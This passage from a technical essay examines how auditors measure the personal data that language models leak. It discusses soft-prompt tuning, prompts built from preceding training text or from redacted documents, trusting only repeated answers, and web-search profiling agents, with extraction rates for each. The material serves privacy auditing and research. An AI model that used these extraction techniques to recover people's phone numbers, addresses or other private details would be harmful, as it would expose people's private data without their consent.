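Kim and colleagues treat the near misses as a risk, because an attacker with the first seven digits has only 1,000 numbers left to try. But the attacker doesn't know whose first seven digits are right. Trying every ending for all 10,000 people would take ten million calls to reach 112 of them, or about 89,000 calls for each person reached. The model probably guessed many of the correct email usernames from people's names.

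A developer can extract more phone numbers from the model by tuning a "soft prompt", a series of 20 learned vectors placed before the ordinary prompt. Kim and colleagues tuned one on 128 other sets of details from the training data to make the right phone number more probable. With it, the model gave the exact phone number for either 1.3 or 1.5 percent of the 10,000. The preprint and the final version of the paper each give both figures.

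It compares the 1.3 percent with 0.0047 percent for five ordinary prompts, which would be a rise of nearly 280 times. But 0.0047 percent of 10,000 people is less than half a person. A table in the same paper lists five exact matches (0.05 percent) from a single ordinary prompt, so the true rise is probably closer to 30 times. Even so, an audit that uses only hand-written prompts can miss most of what a model would reveal with a better prompt.

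Tuning a soft prompt requires access to the model's weights, so Kim and colleagues also converted the tuned prompt into ordinary words that anyone could type. On OPT-1.3B, the converted prompt raised the average probability of the true phone number 57-fold, but exact matches fell from five to three. On the larger OPT-2.7B, the average rose 16-fold and exact matches went from 14 to 15. An average can therefore rise a lot without exposing more people, which is a good reason to count people instead.

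Kim and colleagues also argue that small probabilities matter when many people use a model. In their example, 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's 100 million users each ask ten times for a detail that the model has a 0.01 percent chance of revealing per request. Those 10,000 users would make 100,000 requests and get about 10 disclosures. The main text gives 100, but the footnote has the correct figure of 10.

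### The chance of at least one correct answer

A detail with a probability of 1/k may not appear in k answers. Each answer misses it with probability 1 − p, so k independent answers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Probability in one answer | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
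| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 29,956 |

Kim and colleagues write that if γ(100) is 0.01, the model will reveal the details of about 1 percent of people within 100 queries. But the table shows that someone just above the threshold has only a 63 percent chance of having their details revealed in that many queries. Reaching 95 percent takes about 3/p queries, where p is the chance per query, which is about 300 queries for that person.

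The people below the threshold are a bigger problem, because γ leaves them out even if they are just below it. If the model gives the true detail a probability of 0.9 percent for each of 10,000 people, γ(100) is zero, but 100 queries per person would be expected to produce the true detail for about 5,950 of them. γ can also overestimate the expected number of people, but by at most 58 percent, because each person it counts has at least a 63 percent chance of having their true detail appear.

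The same thing happened on a small scale with Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Ema. Two queries per person produced the true town for 2.9 of the five on average, but γ(2) counts only Ana and Ben, whose probabilities are above one half. Adding up each person's chance of at least one correct answer avoids both errors and needs no extra data.

The formula assumes that each answer is a fresh random sample from the same prompt. With greedy decoding or beam search, repeating a prompt returns the same answer, but rewording it can change the result substantially. When Luo and colleagues asked their largest model for the email addresses of named people, one wording produced 55 correct addresses and another produced 9. The probability p therefore depends on both the person and the prompt, and auditors should report how many prompts they tried.

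### Larger budgets and larger models

Hayes and colleagues turned the same formula into a definition with two settings. A passage is extractable if n queries produce it at least once with a chance of at least q, which requires

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

γ(k) is close to the case where n is k and q is 63 percent. The auditor doesn't have to send n queries, because running the model once over the passage is enough to calculate p. When Hayes and colleagues did generate 1,000 answers for each of 250 passages, the results agreed with the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to models that generate text by filling in many positions over several passes.

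For 10,000 email passages from the Enron collection, Hayes and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling from the 40 most probable tokens:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Sampling, with no limit on queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The last column doesn't reach 100 percent because this kind of sampling can never produce a passage containing a token outside the top 40. With few queries, greedy decoding gives the higher figure. On Pythia 2.8B, sampling needed more than 17 queries to match it with 50 percent probability, and more than 169 with 99.9 percent probability.

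Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, count a sequence as leaked within X queries if its probability is above 1/X, the rule behind γ. In one of their tests, on names of people, organisations and places, it took between 3 and 81 samples to beat greedy decoding, depending on the data and the sampling method. With 30 queries per sequence, the usual one-query rate understated leakage by a factor of up to 2.14.

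They also looked at individual sequences. Larger models leak more on average, but roughly a third of the sequences were easiest to extract from a model of intermediate size, and some from the smallest. Given a sentence about a German foreign minister, the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, had a 46 percent chance of continuing with "Heiko Maas", higher than any of the larger models. Auditing only a company's largest model can therefore miss leaks from its smaller ones.

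These rates overstate what a stranger could achieve, because both studies used the preceding training text as the prompt. *PII-Compass* (2024) notes that this works far better than hand-written questions like ProPILE's.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and used a book by the same author that appeared after training as a comparison. The paper counted a 50-token passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage of the newer book, excluding the newer book's quotations from older texts. The model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a user could extract only 12.3 percent of it with a 95 percent chance of success within 100,000 queries. The least probable memorised passage would take about 3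 × 10²¹ queries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that "extractable memorization" require both a probability above the comparison and a realistic number of queries. The limit on queries also matters for γ, because a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every string some probability. If k is large enough, γ reaches 100 percent, just as a top-K rate does when K equals the number of candidates.

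A short correct answer is more likely than a long one to come from ordinary prediction rather than memorization. Cooper and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next ten tokens. It did so for 7.54 percent of passages from the training data and, by their estimate, for 1.84 percent of comparable passages written later. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be ordinary prediction. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. Most personal details are much closer in length to ten tokens than to 50. A phone number is harder to predict than the next few words of an encyclopedia article, but an occupation or a home town is often easier.

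A low γ may only mean that the audit used the wrong prompts. As *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out, failing to extract something doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised it.

### Why a query budget is not a shortlist

Hayes and colleagues suggest treating n queries as an "n-sized anonymity set", a group of n items in which the true one can't be told apart from the rest. This makes the query budget resemble the K of a top-K rate, but the answers may not form such a group. The three Cambridge men with Weld's birth date were all real people, and one of them was Weld. A hundred answers to a question about Jane Doe's phone number may include repeats, numbers that belong to nobody and numbers that belong to somebody else, and her real number may be missing.

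Suppose the model has a 1 percent chance of giving the true number on each query and makes up a new one the rest of the time. After 100 queries, the stranger has about a hundred different numbers. There is a 63 percent chance that the true one is among them, but the stranger has no way to tell which it is. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of misuse, writing that attackers cannot tell whether a detail belongs to the target.

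An auditor can recognize the true answer because the auditor already has it. ProPILE's prompts are now part of garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. Its detector compares each output with the detail the tester has stored and accepts partial matches by default. The tool's documentation warns that a model may produce a plausible detail by coincidence. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) keep two counts, one of every distinct string formatted like an email address or phone number, "real or invented", and one of those they can find in the training data. A stranger without the training data could make only the first count.

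Asking more questions usually adds far more wrong answers than right ones. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) attacks models that several organisations have trained together without pooling their data. A wider set of prompts recovered more personal details, but the efficiency of the attack fell to 0.01 percent.

### When repeated answers help

An attacker can look for answers that repeat, which works if the model's wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the true phone number has a probability of 1 percent and the model spreads the rest evenly over 9,900 wrong numbers, each with a probability of 0.01 percent. After 299 queries, there is a 58 percent chance that the true number has appeared at least three times, and only about a 4 percent chance that any wrong number has. An attacker who trusts only numbers that appear at least three times would be right about 93 percent of the time.

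That assumes the model has learned a number for every target. In an open world where it has learned a number for only 1 percent of targets, the attacker would be right about 12 percent of the time. The attacker could require a number to appear four or five times, but would then miss more of the true numbers or need more queries.

The method fails when the model gives a wrong answer more often than the true one. A wrong number with a probability of 5 percent will appear about 15 times in 299 answers, while the true one appears about three times. The stranger looking for the vet had this problem, since the councillor's name came up eleven times and the vet's only six.

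Tiwari and Suh give a real example in which a text in the training data names a Karl Hoerig. Given the words before the name, the model had a 23 percent chance of writing "Stephen Hoerig" and no chance of writing "Karl Hoerig", because the sampling method had excluded it. Repeating the query with this sampling method would therefore never produce the right name.

Two of their other mismatches had even higher probabilities, 92 and 97 percent, but they are not really errors. In one, the model wrote "Gimpo International" where the text had "Gimpo Airport". In the other, the text misspelled the name of Mariano Rajoy, the former Spanish prime minister, and the model spelled it correctly. An audit that looks for exact strings would record no leak in either case.

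Some of the model's most frequent answers are defaults, which the attacker can recognise by asking about invented names. Answers based on the name itself are harder to rule out. The model may repeatedly give jane.doe@gmail.com because people form addresses that way, and the address may belong to a different Jane Doe. It might also give a more famous namesake's home town almost every time.

The temperature also affects how often an answer repeats, whether it is right or wrong. Ten identical answers at a temperature of 0.1 are much weaker evidence than ten at the normal setting.

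An attacker who has another way to check answers doesn't need the model to repeat them. Hayes and colleagues point out that phone numbers and credit card numbers can be tested, so an attacker who gets the right one after several attempts may do as much harm as one who gets it the first time. The effort of checking depends on the number of different answers, which may be much smaller than the number of queries. The stranger looking for the vet had only three names to call. Checking a hundred invented phone numbers would take a hundred calls, and there may be nobody to call to confirm a diagnosis or a debt.

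## What the attacker is assumed to know, and which assumptions fail

How many people an attacker can single out depends heavily on the information the attacker starts with. The journalist who rings bereaved families has a death report and a pile of obituaries, while the stranger looking for the vet has a story about a planning inquiry. Researchers who study released data therefore define several standard attackers and measure the risk from each. Some of their assumptions fail when the attacker questions a language model, though an auditor can repair a few of them.

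### Prosecutor, journalist and marketer

*Protecting Privacy Using k-Anonymity* (El Emam and Dankar, 2008) describes two attackers. A prosecutor knows that a particular person, such as a defendant, is in a file and wants to find that person's record. If f records share the person's quasi-identifiers, a random pick among them is right with probability 1/f. A journalist wants to discredit the organisation that released the file and doesn't mind who is re-identified. The journalist compares the records with a register of the population, and if F people on it fit a record, a random pick among them is right with probability 1/F.

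In El Emam and Dankar's example, a custodian wants to release records on 14 people in groups of at least two, and does so by replacing the year of birth with a ten-year range and deleting three records. A prosecutor is then right at most half the time. The journalist's register lists 31 people, at least four of whom fit any released record, so the journalist is right at most a quarter of the time. El Emam and Dankar conclude that k-anonymity removes more data than necessary if the only threat is a journalist.

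The prosecutor's advantage is knowing that the target's record exists. *Ensuring anonymity in survey panel research* (Mulder, 2014) repeats an earlier list of ways to know this. The file may cover nearly everyone, its members may be easy to identify (bank statements could show who was paid for joining a survey panel), or the person may have told somebody that they are in it. Someone questioning a language model seldom knows that a record of a private person exists, and querying the model helps little, since the eight detection methods that Luo and colleagues tried did only slightly better than guessing.

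A marketer wants to match as many records as possible. *A method for evaluating marketer re-identification risk* (2010) measures the risk by the overall success rate, and *The Costs of Anonymization* relates it to the prosecutor's risk. Each record's risk is one divided by the number of records that look the same. The prosecutor's risk is the highest of these, and the marketer's is the average. For the 200 men and their birthdays, the prosecutor's risk is 100 percent, because some of the men are unique, and the marketer's is 77 percent. *Utility-driven assessment of anonymized data via clustering* says prosecutor risk is usually measured by the share of unique records, which would be 58 percent here.

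The marketer's risk equals the top-1 rate with random tie-breaking, and the top-K rate extends it to a marketer who keeps K names for each person. Both rates are averages over everyone, so they can be low even if a prosecutor could immediately identify a few people.

### An attacker who knows everything

An auditor who tests a file by record linkage has to guess what the attacker knows. Domingo-Ferrer, Ricci and Soria-Comas call this an important limitation in *Disclosure risk assessment via record linkage by a maximum-knowledge attacker* (2015) and avoid it by assuming the worst case. *Privacy by design in big data* (2015) describes such an attacker as someone who has the entire original dataset and the entire anonymised one, and tries to match their records. Any other knowledge makes no difference. Because the attacker already has all the data, they learn nothing new from the matches and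 can only announce them to embarrass the publisher.

For a language model, the equivalent would be someone who has the model and its entire training text. But the model contains no altered records to match with the originals, so this attacker could only find out which passages it can reproduce. An audit that assumes the worst case therefore tests memorisation and reveals little about what a stranger could learn. To measure that, the auditor has to choose what the stranger is assumed to know.

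Antoniou, Dossena and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the risk of re-identification arising from an attack on anonymised data*, show what it looks like to write such decisions down. Their attacker has stolen part of a k-anonymous file of hospital records and is looking for one patient. They assume that:

- the attacker knows the patient is in the full file;
- the attacker knows every quasi-identifier for each of the patient's hospital stays, including how long it lasted, but none of the diagnoses;
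- everyone in the file also appears in the attacker's outside data, where nobody else has the same details;
- the stolen part contains complete patient histories, and every set of patients is equally likely to be in it;
- every group of matching patients in the full file has exactly k members.

Their formula is a sum over the possible numbers of stolen records from the patient's group. It simplifies to

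(1/k) × (chance that the stolen part includes at least one of the k patients in the group)

With 1,000 patients in groups of five, the attacker finds the right record 20 percent of the time with the whole file, 19.4 percent with half of it and 8.2 percent with a tenth. Having only half the file barely hinders the attacker, because a patient whose record is in the stolen half has fewer lookalikes there. Even if just one record in that half fits the patient, it is the right one only one time in five, since it could belong to any of the five people in the group.

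Antoniou and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions inflate the risk. They list them, so a reader who doubts one can see what to change. The five assumptions below are common in linkage studies, though often unstated, and replacing the file with a language model affects each one differently.

### A complete register

Antoniou and colleagues give their attacker outside data on everyone in the file. Powar and Beresford, in *SoK*, a review of 94 attacks on datasets, take up Barth-Jones's name for this idea, the "myth of the perfect population register". They argue that an attack depends on proving that the target is in both datasets. (Weld was a rare case where this was easy, since the news covered his hospital stay and photographs showed him voting.)

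Good registers can be expensive to compile or illegal to use. El Emam and Dankar report that compiling a register of a single profession from semi-public sources in Canada cost between $150,000 and $188,000, and that Canadian law restricts voter lists to election work. They say this is one reason organisations that release data seldom have a register to test against, while an attacker willing to break the law might.

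An attacker who questions a language model must either supply a register of people or rely on the names the model produces. An attacker using a register can't find anyone who is missing from it. If the register lists 65 percent of a city's adults, as the Cambridge voter roll did, the top-K rate for the city's adults can't exceed 65 percent, whatever the model has memorised.

Without a register, people who appear often in the training data are more likely to be listed. The stranger's questions brought up the councillor nearly twice as often as the vet. The number of candidates also isn't fixed, so the result can't be compared with a chance rate.

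An auditor can fix this by choosing a register that a real attacker could get, such as a voter roll or a professional directory, and reporting the count for that register. Benitez and Malin did the same for released records, calculating the risk from each state's voter roll. The count will vary with the register, but readers will know which attacker it applies to.

### A fixed set of quasi-identifiers

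Counting people in groups requires deciding beforehand which details, called quasi-identifiers, define the groups. Critics object that nobody can do this reliably, because nobody knows what an attacker might find out. Powar and Beresford cite a study in which four points of location data, which no standard list of quasi-identifiers includes, were enough to single out 93 percent of people in a population of 60 million.

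*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) gives a counterexample to the claim, made by defenders of deidentification, that experts are good at judging what information outsiders can get. Harvard and MIT published data on students of their online learning platform, EdX, after experts had made it k-anonymous with k set to 5. Cohen identified three of the students through their LinkedIn profiles and found that thousands more might be vulnerable.

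Cohen's main result is that hidden data can leak even if the publisher treats every field as a quasi-identifier. Suppose a publisher needs two rows to look the same and hides whether the two people are rich. If both or neither were rich, the rows would already match in that column and the publisher would have no reason to hide it. The attacker can therefore infer that one person is rich and the other isn't. Cohen proves that large parts of the hidden data can leak in this way from any method that generalises along a fixed hierarchy, such as city to country to continent, and never generalises more than necessary. However, Cohen knows of no software that guarantees it never generalises more than necessary, so the proof doesn't show that any particular product leaks.

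A language model has no fields, so the auditor can't list them all as quasi-identifiers. Any phrase in the prompt can help pick someone out. The stranger knew only that a vet had given evidence at a planning inquiry, and no one listing quasi-identifiers would have thought of that. The auditor also can't count how many people fit that description, because no table records who has given evidence at inquiries.

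This assumption can't be repaired. An auditor can test a chosen set of details, such as occupation, town and one public event, and report how many people the model names from them. But that count applies only to attackers who know those details and word them similarly. An attacker with other, untested details might do much better.

### More details and a narrower search

In record linkage, another correct detail can never make the search harder. Everyone who fits both a birth date and a ZIP code also fits the birth date alone, so the group can't grow, and the true person stays in it. But adding a correct detail to a prompt changes the text that the model continues, which can raise or lower the probability of the right answer.

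Kim and colleagues found that OPT-1.3B produced a person's exact email address about five times as often when prompted with their name and phone number as with their name alone. For phone numbers, adding another detail to the prompt more than doubled the rate.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three models and found no consistent gain. These are the correct email addresses from three wordings of each kind of prompt, added together:

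| Model size (parameters) | Name only | Name and phone number |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 76 | 111 |
| 1.3 billion | 72 | 42 |
| 13 billion | 81 | 91 |

About 80 percent of the addresses that these models got right were at Gmail or similar public domains, and most of them closely followed the person's name. The models were probably guessing from the name, and a phone number can't improve such a guess. But Kim and colleagues' test set included businesses, whose contact details often appear together on many web pages. For a business, a phone number may be enough to make the model produce the other details.

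Luo and colleagues also asked for phone numbers. Given only a name, no model produced a correct one. Given a name and an email address, the three models together produced 17 correct numbers, all in Russian. Luo and colleagues found that in every case the email address in the prompt contained the digits of the phone number. Such overlap may also account for part of the increase that Kim and colleagues found for phone numbers.

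*PII-Compass* assumed that an attacker had bought or stolen a small part of the Enron emails, namely the text that came before the phone numbers of 128 people. The attacker then tried to get the numbers of 1,952 other people from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training data included the emails. With only a name, none of the six wordings tested recovered more than 0.15 percent of the numbers, or about three people's. When the text from before somebody else's number was put in front of the question, the rate rose between 5-fold and 18-fold, reaching 0.92 percent, or 18 people's.

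That result is for the best of the 128 texts, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the answers. An attacker who picked one in advance would do worse, but an attacker can also try them all. For one wording, 3.89 percent of the phone numbers came up at least once across the 128 texts. With 2,308 queries per person, the rate reached 6.86 percent. Some of these may be lucky guesses, because phone numbers at one company often differ only in their last few digits.

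The text about somebody else does not help identify the target, but it makes the prompt more like the emails in the training data. When the researchers compared numerical summaries of the prompts, those with the added text were closer to the genuine passages, while adding computer code moved them further away. Staufer cites *PII-Compass* as evidence that true facts about the target improve extraction, but the experiment did not test that.

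Staufer tested adding other facts about the person to the test sentences, and this lowered the rates for every model. When testing for a person's language, for example, Staufer might first give their citizenship, place of birth and occupation. Staufer suspects that the extra facts make the model spread its probability over more plausible continuations.

WikiMem's scoring suggests another explanation. The score depends on how much more probable the true value is after the real name than after garbled versions of it. Suppose a model gives "French" a probability of 20 percent after a woman's name and 5 percent after the garbled names, a ratio of four. If the prompt also says she is a French citizen born in Lyon, and the garbled names get the same added facts, as the formula implies, the probabilities might become 95 and 94 percent. The name then makes almost no difference, and a rare wrong language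 could easily rank first. WikiMem would record a failure, even though a stranger who asked the model would get the right answer far more often than before.

So the results conflict less than they seem. Extra text helps when it contains part of the answer, when it resembles the passage the model learned, or when anyone could work out the answer from it. WikiMem's correction removes most help of this last kind. Extra text does little if the model has learned nothing about the person. When Staufer gave Mistral Small hints from the Wikipedia pages of five less-known people, the model produced only generalities.

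Chance differences between wordings make all of these comparisons less certain. *PII-Scope* (2024), a framework for comparing such attacks, showed that a single query's success depends heavily on its design, and that repeated queries can raise the leakage rate up to fivefold. All four tests of added text also started from a name, so they don't show whether a third or fourth detail helps a model produce the right name.

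So an auditor can't assume that the prompt with the most details gives the highest count. The auditor could try several combinations of details and count a person if any of them works. Adding combinations can't lower the count, but it takes more queries, and ten details have 1,023 possible combinations. An attacker could also use one detail to get a list of names from the model, then check the other details on the web or in a register. Each detail checked this way can only shorten the list, as in record linkage.

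### People who share a name

Linkage studies usually assume that each record belongs to one person. Antoniou and colleagues allow a patient several hospital stays, but one patient number connects those stays. A language model has no such number, so what it learns about two people called Jane Doe may affect its answers about either of them.

Suppose two women are named Jane Doe, a vet from Hull and a singer from Leeds. When asked for Jane Doe's home town, a model answers Leeds 70 percent of the time and Hull 20 percent. An audit would count only the singer with K set to 1 and both women with K set to 2, but the shortlist doesn't show which woman comes from which town.

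Mixing up two people's details can also cause harm that an audit misses. If the singer has a fraud conviction and the model mentions it when someone asks about the vet, the audit records no leak because the conviction isn't the vet's.

One person may have several names, such as a maiden name, a pen name or a forum username, and a model may connect different facts with each. An auditor who counts names could count this person twice, or miss her if no single name has enough facts attached to it.

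Existing audits mostly leave out the difficult cases. *PII-Compass* cut its 3,100 pairs of names and phone numbers to 2,080, mainly because some people had more than one number. Luo and colleagues kept only passages in which their software found exactly one name. Kim and colleagues paired people with details automatically and acknowledge that some of the pairs may be wrong. These are reasonable ways to get a clean test, but the results provide little evidence about people with common names or complicated records.

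Shared names are also a problem when the attacker starts from details. If the model lists five names and 40 people in the country share each one, the attacker has 200 people to consider. The top-5 rate for names could then be high while the top-5 rate for people is close to zero.

A register with quasi-identifiers partly solves the problem of shared names, because the auditor can use it to count the people who have each name. When an audit starts from names, the auditor can add a detail that separates namesakes, such as "the vet", and treat a fact about the wrong Jane Doe as an error. But the extra words may also change the answer for other reasons, as the conflicting results on added details show.

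### Answers that describe nobody

When an attacker finds five matching records in a complete file, all five belong to real people and one is the target's, but when the attacker asks a language model for Jane Doe's phone number, all of the answers may be made up.

Luo and colleagues prompted their models, without naming anyone, to list personal email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Only 140 of the roughly 48,000 email addresses from the largest model were real (0.29 percent), as were 2,074 of about 740,000 phone numbers (0.28 percent). The output often included general addresses beginning with "info" or "service", which belong to no individual. None of the real ones matched any that the same model had produced when prompted with a person's name or with the preceding training text.

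These are small, older models, and they were given no information about any particular person. An attacker can do much better with a prompt about a particular person, or with a model trained further on personal data, as in the test by Lukas and colleagues on court rulings.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues treat doubt about whether a match is real as a form of protection. They compare the distances between original and anonymised records with the distances to a random dataset. If the two are similar, a person can plausibly deny any match claimed by an attacker. By the same reasoning, someone could dismiss a model's answer about them as invented if the model gives equally confident answers about people on whom it has no information. This deniability may not help someone whose employer believes the answer.

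An attacker can usually check a name more easily than a private detail. Once the attacker has a name, an ordinary web search can often show whether that person fits the known details. If a search confirms a private detail, the detail was usually already public, and the model has only saved the attacker some time. If the search finds nothing, the detail may be a real secret or something the model made up.

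An auditor can therefore repair the assumption for names, and for details such as phone numbers that an attacker can test directly, by counting the checks as part of the attacker's effort. There is no good repair for a diagnosis or a debt, so the auditor can only report precision next to the count to show how many wrong answers come with each right one.

### An attacker who has the surrounding text

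Some language-model audits assume an attacker who has the training text leading up to a secret but not the secret itself. This attacker has no real equivalent in linkage.

*PII-Compass* recovered up to 6 percent of the phone numbers with a single query containing the true preceding text, compared with less than 1 percent with the best of more than a hundred hand-written and machine-written questions. The rate rose steeply as the preceding text grew from 10 to 25 tokens and levelled off above 100.

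The recovery rate from one query with the true text isn't an upper limit on what other attackers can do, because 2,308 queries with other people's text recovered 6.86 percent. But the attacker with the true text could presumably also do better with more queries.

Some of the success comes from the passage itself, as it did with the email addresses in Luo and colleagues' test. On average, 85 percent of each phone number their largest model got right was already in the prompt, often because the text had just given a fax number that differed by a digit or two.

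Few strangers would have the text surrounding a secret but not the secret itself, as Huang and colleagues argued about email addresses. The main exception is a redacted document. A court may publish a ruling without the names, or a website may delete a phone number after a complaint, while a model's training data still includes the unredacted version. Anyone with the redacted copy then has the right prompt for extracting the missing details. Former employees might also remember the standard wording of a company's emails, which would make them more like the attacker in *PII-Compass*.

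Auditors should separately count the people who are exposed only to an attacker with the surrounding text. Including them in the count for strangers would overstate what strangers can do, but leaving them out would miss people who asked for a redaction and probably had a good reason to.

### How the assumptions carry over

None of the five linkage assumptions holds for a language model without some change:

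| Assumption about the attacker | What changes with a language model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has a complete register | The attacker must bring a list or rely on the names the model produces | Repairable, by testing against a register that a real attacker could get |
| Uses a fixed, known set of quasi-identifiers | Any phrase in the prompt can help, even text about someone else | Fails; a count covers only the details tested |
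| Narrows the search with every correct detail | Added details have raised some rates, lowered others and made little difference to the rest | Fails inside the prompt; holds if the attacker checks the extra details elsewhere |
| Finds one record for each person | Namesakes share a name, and one person may have several | Partly repairable, by counting the people behind each name |
| Finds only real records and can check a guess | Many answers are inventions | Repairable for names and phone numbers; fails for most private details |

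## Controls, denominators and a worked count of identifiable people

An auditor who has chosen a register and a set of details can have the model rank the names for each person and count how often the correct name is in the top K. Some people's names will rank in the top K even though the training data never mentioned them, so the raw top-K rate overstates what the model has memorised.

### Hits that don't come from memorisation

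A random ranking of 1,000 names puts the right one in the top ten 1% of the time. Plausible guesses based on the details can raise that rate. If the details include a birthplace in Poland, a model will probably rank Polish surnames higher, so a woman called Kowalska moves up the list whether or not its training data included anything about her.

Audits that start from a name have the same problem. Luo and colleagues compared email addresses and phone numbers from their models' training data with others that were not in it. The models assigned higher probability to details that overlapped more with the prompt, and the pattern was much the same in both groups. They also reproduced exactly some details that were not in the training data. Luo and colleagues therefore propose counting only answers that overlap little with the prompt. When they excluded answers with an overlap of half or more,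 recovery from the preceding text fell almost to zero.

That rule is too strict for counting people. It drops a woman whose address is her own name at Gmail even if the model learned the address from its training data. Comparing people like her with similar people who were not in the training data keeps her in the count and still removes the guesses.

A model can also infer personal details from the text in the prompt. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as age, income and place of residence. In one example, GPT-4 places a writer in Melbourne because of a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers there use. The first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time, and one of the first three was right up to 95 percent of the time. The second figure is inflated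 because 311 of the dataset's 1,184 labels are a person's sex, which three guesses are almost certain to get right. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found nothing beyond a few common links and quotations.

The models in that test date from 2023, and newer ones are probably better at it. If an auditor pastes in a paragraph about someone, the model may infer the person's town from the text, even if that person was not in its training data.

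Web search is the source of hits that is easiest to overlook. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that takes a person's name and affiliation and searches public pages. Its profiles were over 90 percent accurate, and each took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. Such an agent can profile people the model has not memorized, and the paper distinguishes "endogenous" risks, which come from a model's weights, from "exogenous" risks, which come from what it finds and pieces together. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that models with web access can profile social media users from a username alone.

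An auditor who wants to know what training revealed should switch search off. With search on, the test measures what a stranger using the product could find out, which matters more to the person concerned but reveals little about the training data.

### The excess rate

The way to separate memorisation from the rest is to run the same test on control persons, who resemble the people in the training data but do not appear in it. The excess rate is the difference:

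excess rate at K = top-K rate among people in the training data − top-K rate among control persons

If the right name is among the first ten for 9 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the controls, the training data account for 5 percentage points. The other 4 points come from chance, guesswork and inference. The 5-point excess gives the number of additional people exposed, but not which of the hits they are.

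The subtraction only works if the auditor uses the same kinds of details to describe both groups, because a control person described by occupation alone is harder to find than someone described by occupation, town and a court case.

The choice of names on the candidate lists can also bias the results. If the auditor lists one person from the training data with 999 invented names, the model may rank the real name first merely because it is familiar, whatever details are in the prompt. The audit would then record a hit even though the model has not linked the details to the person. Conversely, if a control person is listed among people from the training data, the control rate can fall below chance. One remedy is to rank the people in the training data only against one another, and the controls only against one another. The auditor can also test for familiarity by pairing each name with somebody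 else's details. A name that still ranks near the top does so because it is familiar.

A poor comparison can make a harmless attack look serious. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of an attack on anonymised data that guesses the sex of construction workers with 98 percent accuracy. That is far better than a coin toss, but if 98 percent of construction workers are men, anyone could do as well by always answering "male".

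Some privacy studies have overstated leakage because they lacked an adequate control. In 2014, researchers reported that a model for choosing doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, leaked information about patients in its training data. Their attack beat guesses from overall frequencies by 22 percent, but it did only 3 percent better on those patients than on patients whose data had not been used. In 2021, a Census Bureau analysis argued that the published 2010 tables let an attacker infer people's race and ethnicity. Francis showed a year later that assuming everyone on a block belonged to its majority group worked even better. The Bureau's revised analysis in 2023 found 95 percent precision for 0.3 percent of the population.

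Francis and Wagner conclude that the baseline should be the best prediction possible by any method without the target's own record. Control persons instead show what this particular model would guess without that record. Both baselines are useful in an audit of a language model. Huang and colleagues' simple rule about name patterns predicted email addresses at a known domain better than the model did, so an attacker would have done better without the model, even if it had memorised some of the addresses.

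They also prefer to divide the difference by one minus the control rate. An attack that raises a score from 0.75 to 0.95 leaves much less doubt than one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.3, though both gain 0.2. The relative measure is 0.8 for the first and 0.22 for the second. For counting people, the plain difference is better because multiplying it by a population gives a number of people. When the control rate is as low as 1 percent, the two measures are almost equal.

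### Finding control persons when the training data are secret

The training data of a few open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, are public, and an auditor can search them for names. The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish theirs, so an outsider can't easily tell who belongs in which group.

Membership inference tests use a model's behaviour to judge whether a text was in its training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns the text unusually high probability. Researchers often score them by the chance that a text from the training data ranks above one from outside it, so guessing scores 50 percent. The eight tests that Luo and colleagues tried scored between 50 and 60 percent. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known tests, which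 requires training many comparison models. It still scored below 70 percent in practical settings on models of up to a billion parameters. No outsider could afford to train comparison models for a leading commercial system.

Mistakes in sorting people shrink the excess rate in a predictable way:

measured excess = true excess × (share of the first group who are really in the data − share of the controls who are really in the data)

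If those shares are 80 and 30 percent, the audit finds half of the true excess. If the test is barely better than guessing, the shares are nearly equal and the audit finds almost no excess, however much the model has memorised. The formula assumes that the test's mistakes are unrelated to memorisation. A test that recognises only the best-memorised people would make the audit overstate the excess, because the first group would contain unusually many of them.

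*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a broader objection. To show that a model was trained on a text, one has to know how often the test gives a false positive, which requires knowing how the same model would behave without the text. Nobody outside the company that trained the model can retrain it to find out.

A common substitute is material that appeared after the model's training cutoff. Zhang and colleagues point out that such material differs from older text in its topics and the events it mentions, so a model may treat the two differently even if it trained on neither. People who first appear in the news after the cutoff may also be younger or have newer jobs. Choosing people who first appeared just before and just after the cutoff reduces these differences, but it limits the audit to people whose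 details have had little time to be repeated online. Developers may also add later data without changing the official cutoff date.

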